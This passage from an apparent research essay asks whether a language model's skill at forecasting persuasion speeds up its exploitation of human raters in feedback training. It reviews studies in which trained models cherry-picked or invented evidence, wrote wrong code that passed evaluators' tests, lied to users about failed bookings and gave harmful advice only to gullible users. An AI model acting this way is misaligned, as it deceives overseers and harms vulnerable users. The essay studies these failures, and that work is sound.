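Suppose the council prints the leaflet with the highest forecast instead of picking one of its ten at random. Each leaflet's true effect $\tau_i$ has a part that the forecast captures and a part that it misses:

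$$\tau_i = \mu + \sigma\left(r z_i + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect, $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true effects, $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, and $z_i$ is the leaflet's forecast in standard units. The missed part, $\varepsilon_i$, is unrelated to the forecast and averages zero, even for the leaflet with the highest forecast. The expected gain is therefore

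$$G = r\,\sigma\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

The council benefits from true effects, so the noise-adjusted correlation is the relevant one. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's correlation on the megastudies is 0.61 for survey answers and 0.33 for behaviour in the field. With a spread of 1 point, the council gains about 0.94 points at the survey correlation and 0.51 at the field correlation, compared with 1.54 for a perfect forecaster.

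The 1-point spread is an assumption, but the archive of campaign advertisements supplies measured spreads to put in its place.

| Messages | Spread of true effects (points) | Gain at survey accuracy | Gain at field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 2018 downballot advertisements | 1.4 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 2020 downballot advertisements | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2020 presidential advertisements | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

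At the accuracy found in surveys, using forecasts to choose an advertisement would yield one 35% to 57% more persuasive than the average advertisement in the same races. These figures overstate the gain when the advertisements are very similar. If GPT-4's errors stay the same size while the spread in the advertisements' effects shrinks from 1 point to 0.3, its correlation falls to about 0.22 and the gain in presidential races drops from 0.28 points to 0.10.

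The British persuasion experiments give another rough measure of the spread in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies. The best one beat a basic request to be persuasive by 2.29 points, and some did worse than the basic request, so the full range was wider than 2.29 points. Eight draws from a bell curve span about 2.85 standard deviations on average, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points. The assumed standard deviation of 1 point is therefore reasonable for political messages.

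Knowing how audiences differ would add less. The earlier formula for the gain from tailoring took each leaflet's average effect as known. If a model has to forecast the averages too, and forecasts the gaps between two equal groups (whose spread is $\sigma_d$) with a correlation of $r_d$, choosing a message for each group beats a random choice by

$$G = e_n\sqrt{r^2\sigma^2 + \frac{r_d^2\sigma_d^2}{4}}$$

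If $\sigma$ is 1 point and $\sigma_d$ is 2, GPT-4's noise-adjusted correlation of 0.41 for party differences raises the gain from 0.94 to 1.13, and its correlation of 0.17 for gender differences raises it to 0.97. Both estimates are optimistic, since the raw correlations for those groups were about zero. They also assume that the model can identify each reader's group. If it can't, there is no extra gain.

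### How many ratings a forecast is worth

A developer can also learn which messages convince people by asking them. Suppose $N$ people rate each message, and a single rating has random noise with a standard deviation of $s$. The average of $N$ ratings correlates with the message's true effect at

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2/N}}$$

Setting this equal to the forecast's correlation $r$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of ratings per message that would be as informative as the forecast:

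$$N = \left(\frac{s}{\sigma}\right)^2 \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

If the noise in individual ratings is ten times the spread between messages, a forecast with a correlation of 0.61 is as informative as about 59 ratings of each message, and one with a correlation of 0.33 is as informative as about 12.

The ratio of noise to spread varies enormously from one setting to another. A yes-or-no answer about the road charge has noise of about 50 points. On the 100-point scales of the British experiments, it was about 15 points per person after adjusting for people's starting opinions, judging by the standard error of one comparison among some 3,600 participants. For people who judge the quality of a model's output, the best available clue is how far two of them agree. If their ratings of the same output correlate at $\rho$, then $(s/\sigma)^2 = (1-\rho)/\rho$. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language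 Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a correlation of 0.63 between people judging whether computer programs were correct. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common form of feedback training.)

| Setting | Noise ÷ spread | Ratings matched by a 0.61 forecast | Ratings matched by a 0.33 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers, 1-point spread | 50 | 1,480 | 305 |
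| British 100-point scales, 1-point spread | 15 | 133 | 27 |
| Assumed ratio | 10 | 59 | 12 |
| Raters who agree weakly (ρ = 0.1) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Judges of programs (ρ = 0.63) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For the council, the forecast would be worth 1,480 readers per leaflet, almost as many as the 1,700 in its trial. For a developer whose raters agree as closely as the judges of programs did, it would be worth less than one rating. That last row probably understates the forecast's value, because raters choosing between two answers to the same question would probably agree less than those judges did. The correlation of 0.63 covers programs for many different problems, so some of the agreement may come from easy problems that nearly every program solved.

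A forecast also adds less as ratings accumulate. If its errors are unrelated to those in the ratings, a forecast as informative as 59 ratings helps as much as collecting 59 more. When the noise in each rating is ten times the spread of the true effects, 59 ratings alone correlate with the true effects at 0.61, and adding the forecast raises this to 0.74. With 1,000 ratings, the forecast raises the correlation only from 0.953 to 0.956.

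Developers typically collect a few ratings of each of many thousands of answers, rather than 1,000 ratings of one, and the reward model learns what the highly rated answers have in common. Suppose a model's forecast of how much confident wording raises approval is typically off by 2 points. If raters approve or reject each answer and half the answers are confident, 2,500 ratings estimate the effect as precisely as the forecast does. After 100,000 ratings, the error falls to about 0.3 points, and an average that weights the two estimates by their precision would give the forecast about 2% of the weight. Pooling ratings works for features that recur across questions, such as length or confidence, but it teaches the reward model much less about a misleading argument that suits only one question.

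### How a modest forecasting skill could still matter

Feedback training can only reward answers that the model produces. If a model gives a certain kind of misleading answer once in a million tries, a training run that samples 100,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including one. A model that can forecast what readers find convincing might give such answers more often from the start. If that raised the rate to one in 10,000, about ten would appear in the same run, and raters could then reward them.

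Small advantages can also build up during training. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use a slightly more convincing style, and each training step multiplies the odds of that style by 1.02. After 100 steps, 7% of the answers use it, and after 300 steps 79% do. However, the initial share matters less as training continues. If forecasting skill had doubled it to 2%, the model would reach any given share only about 35 steps sooner.

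Wrong answers may also vary much more than political messages in how convincing they are. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, evaluators accepted 41% of a model's wrong answers before feedback training. If two evaluators' verdicts on the same wrong answer correlated at only 0.1, the share of evaluators accepting an answer would have a standard deviation of about 16 points across wrong answers. Using a forecast to choose the most convincing of ten wrong answers would then raise acceptance by about 15 points if the forecast were as accurate as GPT-4's on the survey megastudies, and by about 8 if it were as accurate as GPT-4's in the field. But this variation would also make ratings more informative, so choosing by five ratings per answer would do as well as the better forecast.

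### Why raters are a different audience

All these calculations assume that GPT-4 predicts raters' responses as accurately as those of survey respondents. Survey respondents have no particular reason to look for faults in a leaflet, whereas a rater's job is to find them. Wen and colleagues paid the people who checked their model's answers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and gave them the passage that the question was about. A message that persuades a resident to support a road charge may do little to persuade a rater who has the source. Tests on recorded arguments are somewhat closer to the rater's task, and the models' accuracy on those tests was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4.

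The prompt also doesn't normally include a paid rater's age, politics or habits, so the model would gain almost nothing extra by tailoring its answers to the rater. Exploitation of ordinary users is more worrying because their messages reveal things about them.

GPT-4's forecasts also came from averaging many simulated answers, and a model writing a reply doesn't normally do anything similar. It might have learned a shortcut with the same result, or a model that reasons at length could do some of the simulation explicitly. Either way, a model's ability to forecast when asked doesn't show that it uses forecasts when it writes.

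The most basic objection is that training on rewards can lead a model to exploit a weakness without any forecast. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a computer game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because that scored points, without any representation of what its designers wanted or would notice. Similarly, a language model could start to write longer answers because they happened to score well, without any understanding of why raters liked them.

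### Models that learned to mislead their evaluators

Two experiments from 2024 show how far a model can get with reward alone. Wen and colleagues applied standard feedback training to two small, 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged the models' work on 250 questions from each task before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could write and run their own tests of the programs.

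| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved, so most of the extra approval went to answers that were no better. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training, the reading model cherry-picked or invented evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

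The programming result shows how a model can exploit evaluators without forecasting their behavior itself, because the researchers had built a forecast into the reward. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The trained model produced programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

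The reading models are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 and trained it to imitate human-written answers and arguments, so any forecasting skill it had would have come from text prediction and imitation, not from feedback. A Llama 2 model ten times as large scored below chance at picking the more convincing side in the debate.org test, though awkwardly formatted answers may explain part of that. The smaller model was therefore probably a poor forecaster. If so, weak forecasting did not stop it from learning to mislead. The 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers also exceeds the 15 points that a single choice among ten would have gained in the example above.

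In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. The conversations included therapy sessions, travel bookings and political questions. In each round, the researchers sampled the chatbot's replies, collected the users' ratings and trained on them.

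The chatbot started out almost entirely harmless. Within a few rounds of training, it was lying about failed bookings and encouraging users who wanted to take drugs. The training method searched for such tactics only by sampling replies at random, and Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough.

In one version of the therapy sessions, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot also learned to give such advice to those users and behave normally with everyone else. It therefore learned from reward the kind of audience difference that GPT-4 forecast poorly. But the cues were unusually clear, because a vulnerable user's background implied that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Chatbots seldom have such descriptions of real users.

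The trained models showed little sign of planning around what users would reward. When Williams and colleagues gave them a hidden space to reason in, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified the behaviour that training had rewarded. Written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model reaches an answer, so this is only weak evidence that the models were not forecasting users' reactions.

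The design of the experiment also suggests that forecasting ability does not lead to exploitation by itself. In three of the four types of conversation, the same Llama model that Williams and colleagues were training also rated the replies. The chatbot therefore had about the best possible basis for forecasting its raters, yet before training it almost never exploited them. Its safety training probably held it back, and a model without such training might behave differently. Because the rater in these conversations was a model, the experiment is also limited evidence about people, whose weaknesses may be harder to find by random sampling.

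### Choosing persuasive replies with a trained forecaster

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested using a model's forecasts to choose messages for real people rather than simulated users. They trained GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first of their three British experiments. The model learned to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how much the participant's opinion would move by the end. To keep it from memorising the data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, any thumbs-up and the participant's ratings of the conversation. In later experiments, a chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

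Choosing messages by forecast added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 for two Llama models without a developer's feedback training. It made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the forecasts were. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so each choice of reply added about 0.33 points if all the choices contributed equally. The expected highest of 12 draws is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the forecast's correlation multiplied by the spread of the replies' effects is about 0.2 points. The advantage per reply was very small, and it became useful only because the system applied it at every turn.

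For commercial models that had already gone through a developer's own training, the gain averaged 0.63 points. It was −0.08 points in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, but the second experiment's figure has a standard error of nearly half a point, so the two are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' draft replies differed less from one another (a smaller $\sigma$ in the formula), which left the reward model less to choose from. If so, feedback training may use up some of the gain that forecasts could offer later.

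Selecting for persuasion made the Llama models slightly less accurate. They made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no more than when they asked it only for facts (a non-significant difference of −0.73 points). The loss of accuracy looks like a side effect of making more claims.

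Two versions of GPT-4o fit this pattern. The March 2025 version moved people 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale, and only their later training seems to have differed. OpenAI's methods are not public, so the cause could be feedback from raters or something else.

The experiments also don't show how well GPT-4o could forecast persuasion before it was trained on the 56,283 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the reward model's choices with no selection, but they did not have GPT-4o without this training choose among the same replies. That would show whether the skill came from the conversations or was already there. Kolluri and colleagues' results suggest that training on people's responses helps, although their clearest gains were in predicting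 how answers are distributed, not in ranking messages.

In 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues found no benefit from a form of feedback-style training. They began with a small Llama 3.1 model that readily followed requests to be persuasive. Training on conspiracy texts had removed its remaining refusals. They trained one copy on persuasive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, then trained a further copy on pairs of arguments for the same claim, rewarding the one that had changed a reader's mind more. Each of 835 Americans read either a neutral text or texts that one of the models had tailored to them, on ten issues such as whether to keep the penny in circulation.

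Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, and preference training added only 0.03. With about 167 people in each group, the standard error of the second figure is about 0.11, so a gain of up to 0.24 remains possible. The preference pairs were also noisy because each score came from a single reader's change of opinion, although Dalmiere and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 2 points. If two readers' reactions to the same argument correlate at 0.2, about four-fifths of the gap between a winner and a loser is due to chance. Preference training on such data may fail even when a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations succeeds.

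Taken at face value, the result is still relevant to the exploitation of raters. GPT-4, which had gone through full feedback training, moved people no more than the neutral text did (−0.01). If learning to please raters had made GPT-4 broadly more persuasive, some sign of it should have appeared here. But a model may learn to make a wrong answer look right to someone checking it without getting better at arguing about Puerto Rico's statehood.

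### Measuring the forecast before the training

None of these experiments scored the model's forecasts of its audience before training. Wen and colleagues measured correctness, approval and evaluators' mistakes. Williams and colleagues measured reward, harmful behaviour and scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitude change. Their results show that training can produce misleading or persuasive models, but not whether models that forecast well become misleading or persuasive sooner or to a greater degree.

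The missing measurement would take less than half of the 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen and colleagues' original study. Researchers could sample ten answers from the starting model to each of the study's 250 reading questions, keep the wrong ones, and ask the model which of them evaluators would accept. Evaluators would then judge those answers. Using only wrong answers matters because a model could otherwise score well by knowing which answers are right. If half the answers were wrong, 1,250 judgements at three minutes each would take about 63 hours. If the model's forecasts had a true correlation of 0.33 with acceptance, and two evaluators' judgements of the same answer correlated at only 0.1, the raw correlation within questions would be about 0.10, roughly three standard errors from zero.

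To test whether forecasting skill speeds up exploitation, researchers would have to vary the skill while keeping everything else the same. They could use two copies of one model, because if they compared different models, the stronger forecaster would usually be larger and better at other tasks too. They would train one copy to forecast the results of persuasion experiments and the other on equally many survey questions that involve no message. Both copies would then go through identical feedback training, with evaluators checking their answers at regular intervals. If the copy trained to forecast persuaded evaluators to accept wrong answers after fewer ratings, the skill would have guided the exploitation. If both copies became persuasive at the same rate, the exploitation would have come from training on the ratings.
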